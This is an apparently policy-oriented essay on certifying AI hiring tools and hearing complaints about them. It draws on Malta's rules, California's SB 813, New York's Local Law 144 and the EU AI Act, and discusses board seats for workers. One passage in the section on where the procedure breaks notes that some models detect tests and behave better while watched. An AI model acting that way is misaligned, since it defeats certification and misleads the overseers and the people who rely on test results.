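Suppose 1,000 systems apply and 80% of them are sound. Sound systems pass 90% of the time. All the figures in this example are invented. The table shows what happens if the assessor catches 70% of faulty systems and if it catches only 30%.

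| Out of 1,000 applicants | Assessor catches 70% of faulty systems | Assessor catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, certified | 720 | 720 |
| Faulty, certified | 60 | 140 |
| Sound, refused | 80 | 80 |
| Faulty, refused | 140 | 60 |
| Chance that a certified system is sound | 92% | 84% |

The last row is the share of certified systems that are sound, which is 720 out of 780 in the first case and 720 out of 860 in the second.

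An employer who picked at random from the systems submitted for certification would have an 80% chance of getting a sound one. Picking from those the careful assessor certified raises the chance to 92%, which cuts the risk of a faulty system from 20% to 8%. The careless assessor raises the chance only to 84%. It could still truthfully advertise that more than four in five of the systems it certified were sound, because most of those submitted were sound already. Buyers who had used only a few certified systems would find it hard to tell which assessor was careful.

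The careful and careless assessors are easier to tell apart by their refusals. A system refused by the careful assessor is faulty 64% of the time, compared with 43% for the careless one, so most of the developers the careless assessor turns away have done nothing wrong. This is a reason to publish figures on refusals, and perhaps also to let developers appeal.

The result also depends heavily on who applies. If only half the applicants are sound, the chance that a certified system is sound drops to 75% with the careful assessor and 56% with the careless one. A voluntary scheme may attract mainly developers who expect to pass, which makes its certificates look reliable even if the testing is poor. If the law then made the scheme compulsory, weaker developers would also apply, and the certificates would become less reliable even though the testing had not changed.

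Buyers rarely know any of these rates. A certifier could estimate the share of faults it catches by sending its assessors systems with planted faults, much as airports test screeners with hidden weapons.

### How quickly a certificate goes out of date

The 92% applies on the day of the test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer releases a new version every month, and each release has a 3% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody repairs. The chance that the product is still sound falls to 84% after three months, 64% after a year, and 44% after two years, the length of the original Maltese certificate. Malta's rule about re-auditing material changes exists to prevent this, so the figures illustrate what happens when developers do not report their changes or do not realise that they matter.

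After issuing a certificate, a body could keep checking by examining the company or by retesting the product, and existing certificates use both approaches. For ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage AI, an auditor examines whether the company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses its risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. Certificates for management systems like this usually run for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), applies to a product, which testers must retest every quarter.

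In the example, good management lowers the 3%. A company with a sound release process should introduce fewer faults into all its products, including those that no outsider tests. But an auditor of the management system may never find a fault that does get through. Retesting does not directly affect how often faults appear, but it limits how long they last. A second test after three months, with the same rates as the careful assessor's first, would raise the chance that a product which passed was sound from 84% to about 94%, provided that the second test did not miss the same faults as the first.

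If the testers run the same questions every quarter, the developer will learn to pass them, and the fourth test will probably miss any fault that the first one missed. Each retest therefore needs new questions. Certification by repeated testing also costs more than certification by management audit, because an assessor must keep coming back to each product, whereas one audit can cover a company with fifty products.

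The product certificate is more informative than the management certificate for an employer buying a hiring tool, as long as the tests check for bias. The management certificate may matter just as much to a court or hospital that will depend on one supplier for ten years and through many versions of the product.

### Where the procedure breaks

An assessment can be too narrow however often the system is retested. Under the 2023 Maltese rules, a developer applying for the mark of credit chooses which types of control the expert will examine, subject to MDIA's review, and may choose just one. MDIA's web page lists the areas as accountability, availability, confidentiality, integrity and privacy. Fairness is not listed, though controls specific to AI may cover it. The developer of the hiring tool could earn a mark for keeping applicants' data private and display it to employers who are worried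 about discrimination. At the highest level, all the types of control are in scope unless MDIA and the auditor agree otherwise, which is a better default.

Scope is also a problem when the product depends on someone else's model. If the hiring tool sends each application to a language model run by a large American company, that company probably counts as performing a "material function" under the Maltese rules. The developer must then disclose the arrangement, obtain the supplier's full cooperation with MDIA and get approval before switching to another supplier. A small Maltese company is unlikely to get a large American one to open its records. If the supplier updates its model, the hiring tool also changes, even if its developer does nothing.

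Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in ordinary use. This weakens any certificate based on a test the system can detect. Records of real use, like those Malta's forensic node keeps, are harder to distort in this way because the system produces them during its normal work. But they come too late for the people the system has already harmed, and a body that uses them must be able to read them at any time, not only at renewal.

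### What a certificate is worth in court

Maltese law holds developers of certified systems to the English description in the system's blueprint. If the system behaves differently, Ellul and colleagues explain, the description prevails. So if the blueprint states that the hiring tool ignores age, but the tool marks down older applicants, the developer cannot argue that the code is the real specification.

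In February 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which proposed using certificates to protect developers. Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an early version, in which "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the law would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care.

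The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for senators, describes a later version of the bill in which the certifiers had become "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) that could certify and decertify AI models. The briefing does not list the presumption among the bill's provisions, but it reproduces a cost estimate that still refers to a "rebuttable presumption", meaning one that the other side can overturn with evidence.

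The version that became law in September 2026 is much weaker. According to the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, California will designate IVOs as expert auditors, but the statute does not task them with certifying models. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under the law, designating auditors and publishing criteria also does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system.

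The difference between the early and final versions is real but easy to exaggerate. Under ordinary California law, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and the injured person generally has to prove the carelessness. The early bill would not have made developers immune, and its effect would have depended on how much evidence a court required to set the presumption aside. The presumption could still have been a serious obstacle for someone suing over an AI system, since the developer holds most of the records that would show what went wrong.

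The main argument for protection is that companies need a reward for seeking voluntary certification. Examination takes time and money and may expose faults, and Malta's experience suggests that few companies volunteer when all they get is a mark on a website. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, presented it as a way to align business incentives with reducing legal risk. It argued that expert bodies could adapt their standards faster than fixed regulation, and compared them with the bodies behind American accounting standards and the LEED certificate for green buildings. Protection can also be defended on grounds of fairness, because nobody yet knows what a court will regard as reasonable care in developing an AI agent. A developer that has met a demanding published standard has some claim to know in advance that it has done enough.

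However, a certificate is weaker evidence after an accident than before one. In the invented example, only 8% of the systems certified by the careful assessor are faulty. But faulty systems cause more accidents, and if each one harms people ten times as often as a sound one, they cause 45% of the harm from certified systems. For the careless assessor, the figure is 66%. A court sees only the cases in which something has gone wrong, so a presumption based on how certified systems perform in general would favour developers too much. The certificate may also cover a different version of the product, or a different risk, from the one that caused the harm. And a developer that could choose its certifier would have a reason to choose a lenient one.

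Opponents of the January 2026 version included the California Chamber of Commerce, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill lacked clear incentives and sufficient guardrails. The cost estimate raised the concern that a presumption might encourage more lawsuits. A presumption in the developer's favour should, if anything, discourage them, though arguments over whether it applied could well make the remaining cases longer.

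The enacted wording seems the better choice while tests are unreliable, because a judge or jury can give an audit the weight it deserves. A recent Type 2 audit that covered the fault at issue should help a developer a good deal, while a two-year-old review of its paperwork should help very little. But a developer cannot know before a lawsuit how much its audit will count, so the law gives it only a modest reason to commission one. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, so courts may have few such audits to consider before then.

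The clause can also work against developers, because it makes the fact of an audit relevant whether or not the auditor was satisfied. A claimant who obtained the audit report could use it to argue that the developer knew about a weakness and released the product anyway. A developer that expects bad findings therefore has a reason to avoid an audit, and the law allows it to do so.

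## How the body would hear complaints

An assessor examines how a hiring tool treats thousands of applicants, while a complaint comes from one applicant who wants to know why the tool rejected her and whether anyone can correct the decision. To answer her, the body has to reconstruct that decision from the employer's or developer's records.

### A trusted third party

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions about people that computers make alone. Many commentators expected it to give people a right to an explanation of any such decision. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that it would not. The binding article lets a person give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A right to an explanation appears only in the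 preamble, which is not binding.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A lender can describe how its scoring system works in general, including the kinds of data it uses, before it has scored anyone. It can explain why one applicant got a low score, and how much each item in her file counted, only after scoring her. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR guaranteed only the general kind, and that companies could limit even that to protect trade secrets. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the right was not "illusory", since the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information".

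Wachter and colleagues proposed that a trusted third party examine the system and the circumstances of a specific decision without exposing the company's trade secrets. This could also help when an explanation would be too technical for the person affected. Data protection authorities could do this work, or the EU could create a regulator to audit algorithms before use (by certifying them), afterwards, or both. The proposal is only a paragraph long and does not specify who could ask for an examination or what the third party could order.

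In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask which procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. But people still have to suspect that something went wrong before they ask, and evidence from New York suggests that they seldom do.

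### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool.

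The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and a low one does not by itself oblige the employer to act, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

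*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what applicants could find out in practice. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for information on 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University's graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others could decide that the law did not cover theirs, because it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The study's term for this is "null compliance", meaning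 that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A discrimination case may cost such a client far more than the city's fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

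The city mostly waited for people to complain. *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the city told the Columbia News Service in September 2024 that it had received no complaints. By mid-2025 it had received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the department's first two years of enforcement and called its system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.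 The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of them concerning the auditor's independence or the data. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing, about which the public knows least.

*Null Compliance* states that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's audit found that the department did have that power and rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints.

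Its approach may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff, a research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. This could matter more than a better hotline, because investigators who look for violations themselves do not depend on applicants to find them.

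### Why so few people complain

The hotline's failures explain only part of why so few complaints were recorded. If three in four real complaints were misdirected, as three in four test calls were, the two on record would represent about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers.

Most people probably did not know of anything to complain about. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told the Columbia News Service that job seekers are "none the wiser", because a rejection does not come with a reason. If an applicant does suspect that software was involved, the city asks her for the tool's name and type, any notice she received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer illegally gave no notice is the least able to supply these details.

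She also has little to gain. The department can fine the employer, but the fine does not get her the job, and she may want to apply there again.

The number of complaints is therefore poor evidence about whether a tool works. As an invented example, suppose a fault wrongly rejects 200 people in a year, each has a 1 in 500 chance of complaining, and nobody else complains. The chance that the body receives no complaints is 0.998^200, or 67%. If the body thought beforehand that the tool had a 20% chance of being faulty, a year without complaints should lower its estimate only to about 14%.

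If every rejection came with a notice that software was involved and a link for complaints, and 1 in 20 of the wronged applicants used it, the chance of receiving no complaints would fall below 1 in 10,000. A year without complaints would then be good evidence against wrongful rejections on that scale. A body that wants to learn from complaints should make such a notice a condition of the certificate and test its own complaints line, as the Comptroller did.

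### Who may complain, and about what

The first draft of the EU AI Act, from 2021, gave people affected by AI no right to complain under the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the draft for leaving them without remedies. The final Act added a right to complain in Article 85 and a right to an explanation in Article 86.

Under the amended text of Article 85 in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The complainant need not be a victim, so a trade union could complain about software that ranks its members for promotion even if no member wanted to be named.

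An independent body should copy this rule, because a union can find patterns that a single worker cannot see. If 300 members applied for promotion, the union can ask them for their scores and compare men with women, or day shifts with night shifts. It can also protect the member who raised the problem. The Bangladesh Accord, an agreement on factory safety, likewise lets workers complain without revealing their names to the employer.

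An employee of the developer may know more than any union, for instance that the company skipped a bias test to meet a release date. Article 87 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Section 4* lists among its remedies, covers reports of infringements and protection for people who make them. An independent body without legal backing could keep an employee's name secret but could not stop the company from dismissing her if it guessed who she was.

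What a complaint must contain should depend on what the complainant can know. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model may complain about its provider, but they must identify the relevant facts and the provisions at issue (Springlex, *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, 2024). This is reasonable for a software company with engineers and lawyers, but a job applicant should only have to state which job she applied for, when, and what happened. The body can find out whether the employer used an AI tool, which one, and whether it had a certificate.

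The body also needs a rule for complaints that belong elsewhere. In New York, the department handles missing audits and notices, while the city's Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination. An applicant who thinks a tool marked her down because of her race can't reasonably be expected to know which agency handles her complaint. The department promises to forward discrimination claims, which is better than making the applicant start again. Complaints about an auditor's conduct, a subject of California's AB 1405, need a different procedure because the auditor is the one being investigated.

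Article 85 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their work and to have a procedure for them, but it does not entitle the complainant to a decision. By contrast, the GDPR requires a data protection authority to tell the complainant how her case ended. The independent body should do at least that, because people who hear nothing will probably not complain again.

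The AI Act's complaint right has applied since 2 August 2026, but for now it is of little use to a rejected applicant. The duties on high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by member states. Until December 2027, an applicant can complain about a practice that the Act already bans, such as most software for reading emotions at work, but she cannot rely on the high-risk duties.

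### How the body would get the evidence

The investigator needs the applicant's file, the tool's output, the version of the model that produced it, and other applicants' results for comparison. She can then apply Quiniou's test to the applicant's own file, changing one detail at a time. If the developer has deleted the old version, the test may show only how the current one behaves. Records like those Malta required would solve this problem if the company keeps them past the deadline for complaints.

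The explanation under Article 86 is a useful start. A person can demand it when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right is wider in one respect than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which cover only decisions made solely by machine. An employer could not avoid Article 86 on the ground that a recruiter glanced at the system's ranking before rejecting an applicant.

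The duty falls on the employer, which may know little about why the tool gave a low score. The employer may also have little to lose by refusing. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for certain breaches, but the list in Eduverse does not include Article 86. Member states must set penalties for breaches of the Act in general, so the penalty for refusing may vary by country. It is also uncertain how far applicants can use Article 86 before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

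Other public bodies have stronger powers. Article 77 of the Act as published in 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lets public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, demand the documents that the Act requires companies to keep on high-risk systems. If the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were violated, the authority can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. Such an authority comes close to the third party that Wachter and colleagues wanted. An applicant could take her case to an equality body, which could read the technical file without giving it to her.

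New York's experience shows why the body needs such powers over developers as well as employers. Local Law 144 places duties only on employers, but most employers rent their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor the auditors they hire typically have direct access to the training data and inner workings. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules also let the auditor, or whoever sets the standards, decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale, but they will produce little if the official issuing them does not know what to ask for.

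A voluntary certifier cannot issue subpoenas. It can only make cooperation a condition of the certificate, and an employer using the tool may never have agreed to that condition. The certifier could require developers to include a term in their sales contracts that commits every employer who buys a certified tool to hand over records when someone complains. If a company then produced nothing, the body could decide in the complainant's favour, since otherwise a company with something to hide would do best to keep no records.

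### What the body could order

The employer has usually filled the job by the time the body decides, but the body could still order the employer to correct the applicant's file and have a person consider her fairly for the next vacancy. If the fault lay in the tool, the same order should cover everyone it affected. In the invented example above, a single complaint might lead the body to 199 other people who did not know anything was wrong. Because so few people complain, finding the others affected may be the best reason to hear individual complaints.

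Compensation is harder to obtain, because a fine does not compensate the applicant, and compensation usually requires a court or a contract. The AI Act links fines to compensation indirectly, because authorities that set a fine must consider what the company did to reduce the harm people suffered. A developer under investigation therefore has some reason to compensate applicants early.

Fines also need to exceed what the company saves by staying silent. *Null Compliance* puts the highest possible fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days), though the law does not specify whether each applicant or each system counts as a separate violation. A large employer might well prefer paying that fine to publishing evidence that could be used against it in a class action.

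### Appeals

Companies usually get a right of appeal because the body can take something from them. The AI Act requires effective judicial remedies when an authority fines someone, but Article 85 gives no equivalent right to a complainant whose case the authority drops. Recital 170 of the Act leaves other legal remedies open, so the complainant can still sue an employer for discrimination, for example, but would have to pay for a lawyer and might not have the evidence.

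If only companies can appeal, officials risk months of litigation when they uphold a complaint but none when they reject it. Over time, this would push even a fair-minded body towards rejection. Complainants and companies should therefore be able to appeal on the same terms. To keep costs down, appeals could go first to a small outside panel that reads the existing file, and then to a court only on points of law.

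### From a complaint back to the certificate

A complaint can be upheld even if the certificate was right. The employer may have attached another person's record to the application, or used a sound tool in a way its instructions rule out. The certificate could then stand, though similar mistakes by several employers would suggest that the instructions are unclear. If the model caused the wrong score, the body should retest the tool and warn the tool's other customers during the retest.

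The body should record the tool, version and cause for every complaint so that it can notice patterns. Totals alone would mislead, because a tool that ranks five million applicants will attract more complaints than one that ranks five thousand. Even complaints per thousand applicants would favour companies that hide their tools, since people complain more when they know that software was involved. Publishing a ranking based on this rate would give developers a reason not to tell applicants about the software. The body should give more weight to upheld complaints and combine them with the results of its own retests.

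### Judging its own certificates

If a body certifies a hiring tool and then hears a complaint about it, upholding the complaint may mean admitting that its own assessment missed a fault. The body could then lose buyers' trust and developers' fees, and other people might complain too. The regulator that Wachter and colleagues suggested would have faced this conflict if it had audited systems both before and after use, and Malta's authority may already face it.

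There are still good reasons to combine the two roles. The certifier already has the technical file and staff who understand it, and it can suspend the certificate the same day. A separate body would have to learn the system from the beginning, which could take longer than an applicant can wait.

The mildest remedy is to have a separate panel inside the body hear complaints. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, requires that people who did not work on a certification decide complaints about it, or review and approve the decision. This prevents an assessor from having the final say on a complaint about her own work. It does not remove the organisation's interest in the result, because the panel's members have the same employer as the assessor and depend on the same income.

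The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further and separates the roles entirely. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must generally tell the user why. The user can take the dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if it loses. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but the decision does not bind it, and the user can still go to court.

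Under a similar arrangement for AI, the certifier would assess tools, and complaints would go to dispute bodies approved by a regulator. This would work less well for hiring than for social media unless employers had to disclose each automated rejection, because a user notices when her post disappears, but an applicant may not know that software rejected her. A non-binding decision would also be less useful to an applicant, because an employer has to reopen a hiring decision and perhaps disappoint someone else, while a platform can restore a post in seconds. The certifier could make the dispute body's decisions binding by requiring developers, and through them employers, to accept them as a condition of the certificate.

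New York offers some indirect evidence for outside review. The city department found one problem among 32 companies' tools, where the Comptroller found at least 17. The department had not certified any of the tools, so it had no certificate to defend, but its lack of expertise and failure to follow its own procedures seem to have been enough to explain the difference. An internal panel would probably share such weaknesses with the rest of the organisation, whereas an outside reviewer might not.

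Who hears a complaint should therefore depend on what it is about. The certifier can handle complaints about wrong records and careless employers, where speed matters and its own judgement is not in question. If a complaint suggests that a certified tool is faulty, an outside panel should take over, with access to the certifier's file and the power to suspend the certificate. Some complaints that seem to be about records or employers will turn out to involve a faulty tool, so the panel should also review a random sample of the cases the certifier closed itself.

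## Who would sit on the body, and the case for worker seats

Both the board that writes the criteria and the outside panel that can suspend a certificate need members. If the criteria allow a certified hiring tool to shortlist women up to 20% less often than men, a majority of the board voted for that limit. Engineers can measure the gap, but measuring it does not determine how large a gap applicants should have to accept.

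### Four kinds of board

The body could be a board of experts, like the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which Fathom cited as a model for California's verifiers. That board has seven full-time members, who must cut their ties with former employers. Members of such a board know the subject and don't work for anyone in the industry. But many people who know enough about AI to qualify have worked for the companies that sell it, and may share those companies' assumptions about what is reasonable.

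A board of officials, such as the EU's AI Board, answers to governments, and voters can at least indirectly replace the people who appoint it. But governments buy AI for policing and welfare, so the officials may have to judge software that their own colleagues use.

On a stakeholder board, each group with an interest gets seats. Zuegel (2024), in *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI*, gives the example of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and whose governance includes campaign groups, trade unions, manufacturers and retailers. The council divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting weight, so the economic chamber's share of the vote stays the same however many timber companies join.

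The fourth kind of board gives half the seats to employers and half to unions, under a neutral chair. The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety used this model.

Who appoints the members also matters. The unions in the Accord chose their own members, but a governor who appoints the "worker representative" can choose someone the unions don't know. A stakeholder board appointed entirely by one minister may behave much like a board of officials.

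### Who can block a decision

On a board of *n* members where a decision needs *q* votes in favour, *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it. On a seven-member board, four members can block a decision that needs a simple majority of four, and three can block one that needs five votes.

The table compares two seven-member boards. One has a single worker seat, and the other has three employers, three union members and a voting chair.

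| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | One worker seat out of seven | Three employers, three union members, one chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | The worker needs three allies to block | Either side needs the chair to block |
| 5 | 3 | The worker needs two allies | Either side can block alone |
| 6 | 2 | The worker needs one ally | Any two members can block |
| 7 | 1 | The worker can block alone | Any member can block alone |

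A single worker seat therefore gives workers a voice but little power, unless the rules require near-unanimity, in which case every other member can also block a decision. On the equal board, if decisions need a simple majority, the chair decides whenever the two sides disagree, so the choice of chair may matter more than any other appointment. If the chair has no vote, a proposal that splits the board three to three fails.

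If the board needs five votes for every decision, three union members could stop a hiring tool from getting a certificate, but three employers could also stop the board from withdrawing a certificate from a faulty tool. A high threshold favours whatever happens if the board does nothing. The board could avoid this by requiring five votes to grant a certificate but only three to suspend it until someone retests the tool.

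### Proposals that name the members

UNI Global Union is a federation of service-sector unions that represents more than 20 million workers. Its 2017 *Top 10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* recommends global and regional governance bodies for "Decent Work and Ethical AI". The bodies' members would include AI designers, manufacturers, owners, developers, researchers, employers, lawyers, civil society organisations and trade unions. The bodies could recommend compliance procedures, and whistleblowers would have a way to report problems.

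The principles do not specify how many seats each group would get. If each of the nine got one, five would go to employers and to those who design, make, own or develop AI, and one would go to the unions. Some designers and developers belong to unions, so the balance might be less lopsided. Even so, a union federation would have been wise to specify how many seats unions would get.

UNI Europa ICTS (2019), the federation's European branch for information and communication technology, also proposed a public, independent mechanism to audit algorithms, with unions as active participants. It suggested that a European group of observers could act as the watchdog. Its second proposal was for each company to have a council of workers and managers that would check algorithms, answer employees' inquiries and help whistleblowers. Such a council could supply evidence to an independent body, though it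 would not be one itself.

The European Trade Union Confederation, which brings together national union federations, adopted resolutions on AI in 2020 and 2022. The second called for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. Both focus more on workplace rights, such as consultation and collective bargaining, than on seats in a certifying body. This is a reasonable priority for a union, since a works council can object to a tool before the employer starts using it, while a certifying body may not hear about it until a year later.

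Zuegel's paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, an international non-profit, is the most specific about how representation would be divided. She proposes that an independent non-profit led by civil society run a voluntary label for "public interest AI", modelled on Fairtrade. Half of the body's representation would come from the Global South, meaning mostly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Accredited certifiers would do the assessments, and the criteria would cover the provider's employment conditions as well as the system.

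Zuegel worries that industry and government could capture the label if they were included, but that excluding them may provoke a backlash or rival labels. Zuegel concludes that they could have a "symbolic" place. This compromise seems unstable, because a company that wants influence has little reason to accept a symbolic place when it could help found a friendlier label. Regional balance also doesn't guarantee a place for workers. A bank executive from São Paulo and a woman in Nairobi who labels training data would both count towards the half from the Global South, but they would probably vote differently.

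### What happened to California's seven seats

California came close to giving workers a seat by law. In the version of SB 813 that the state Senate passed in January 2026, a commission would have designated the independent verification organisations. The 16 June draft gave the commission seven members and instead had it write standards for AI audits and criteria for the verifiers. The commission would not have certified any AI system itself.

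On 1 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the draft along with amendments that the bill's author had accepted. The amendments changed three of the seven seats.

| Seat | Who would fill it in the June draft | Who would fill it after the July amendments |
|---|---|---|
| AI business with more than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| AI business with fewer than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
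| Academic who researches AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers' legal and economic interests | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accountancy | President of the state accountancy board, or a designee | Governor, from accountants with experience of AI assurance |
| Attorney General | The office-holder, or a designee | The office-holder, or a designee |

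The advocacy group Encode had asked for the legislature to appoint a meaningful share of the members, so that no single branch of government had undue influence. The amendments only partly achieved this, because the Governor's appointments fell from five to four, which is still a majority of the seven members.

The change to the accountancy seat attracted less attention but may have mattered as much. The president of the accountancy board heads a public agency that licenses accountants, whereas the new member would have represented the accounting and auditing profession, whose firms could sell the audits that the commission's standards would shape. Under a simple majority, the accountant and the two business members would have needed one more vote to pass a standard, while the worker and civil society members would have needed two.

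The worker seat was also conditional. If another bill, AB 1709, created an "e-Safety Advisory Commission", that commission would have taken over the work and the list of seats would have lapsed.

The whole commission was eventually removed from the bill. According to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026), that day's amendment only removed "contingency language", which had tied the bill to the passage of AB 1405. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists the next amendments, from the author, on 24 August, so the commission was almost certainly dropped then. The Assembly passed the bill six days later by 67 votes to 6, and no senator voted against the final version. The Governor signed it on 9 September.

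The statute gives the work to the Government Operations Agency and requires it to "consult as appropriate with any of the following", followed by a list of nine categories. Labour shares one category with consumer protection and civil society organisations, while companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it have one each. The agency could probably comply without consulting a union. It must also convene working groups, but the statute, as reproduced by GovBuddy, names only engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts as participants. The groups may include other people, but nobody else has a right to attend.

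The legislative history gives no reason for dropping the commission. Business opposition may have contributed, and so may the lack of anyone to defend the worker seat. No trade union registered a position for the July hearing.

### What a worker would bring

The best argument for worker seats is that workers know how employers use a system. UNI Europa ICTS describes how software that scores employees on a few measured tasks can make the rest of their work worthless. A nurse who stops to help a new colleague falls behind on the measured tasks. An assessor who compares the scores with the software's records will find the scores correct, because the records do not include the help. A nurse on the board would know to ask about this unrecorded work.

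The body could also get this knowledge from interviews, without giving the interviewees a vote, but the interviewer chooses the questions, and a board with no experience of such software may not think of the right ones. Union members can bring technical knowledge too. The advisory group for Cant's *AI for Fair Work* (2022) included officials from unions in France, Sweden, Denmark and Germany, and the Swedish union represents graduate engineers.

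Worker seats can also offer some protection against retaliation. A union official on the board, whose salary the employer does not pay, could raise misuse of the tool that a recruiter is afraid to report herself. This works only if the recruiter knows and trusts the official. Even then, in a team of three, the employer may guess who told the official.

Another argument for worker seats is legitimacy. Because the two common measures of fairness generally conflict, a board that picks one decides who will be harmed by the tool's mistakes. Those people have a claim to take part in the decision. A parliament has a better claim to set the basic objectives, because all citizens elect it, whereas only union members choose union leaders. But legislatures leave many choices open, as California's did when it told an agency to work out the criteria for verifiers, and somebody unelected then has to make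 them.

### Objections to worker seats

A union representative on the board answers to the union's members, so a company could reasonably doubt that its product will be judged fairly. A union counts as a second party here, and a body run by unions alone could hardly call itself independent, nor could one run by software companies. The product-certification standard ISO/IEC 17065 requires a safeguard against any single interest predominating, but it does not require excluding everyone with an interest. The conflict is also much stronger in individual cases than in general rules, so union and company members could vote on the criteria for all hiring tools but stay out of decisions on particular tools.

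Equal boards risk deadlock, especially if each side can block a decision alone. Companies that want a certificate lose money while the board argues, and people harmed by a certified tool may wait just as long for a suspension. A neutral chair, different voting thresholds for different decisions and a right to take disputes to an arbitrator reduce the problem, though each moves some power from the members to someone else.

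The objection about workers without unions is harder to answer. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and the workers whom software manages most closely, such as couriers for delivery apps, are often not legally employees. A union may also defend its members' jobs at the expense of people trying to enter the occupation. The California draft partly addressed this by calling for someone who represented workers' "legal and economic interests", without requiring a union official. An employment lawyer or the head of a couriers' association could have qualified, but so could someone without the backing of any organised workers.

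Even good worker representation leaves out some of the people AI systems affect. People rejected by a hiring or tenant-screening tool do not work for the company or landlord using it, and the workers who use a court's sentencing software are judges and clerks, not defendants. The case for worker seats is therefore strongest for software that manages employees, weaker for hiring tools and weak for sentencing software. A body that covers many sectors could have a permanent core of members and add others for each type of product, so that tenants' groups vote on criteria for tenant screening and unions vote on criteria for shift scheduling.

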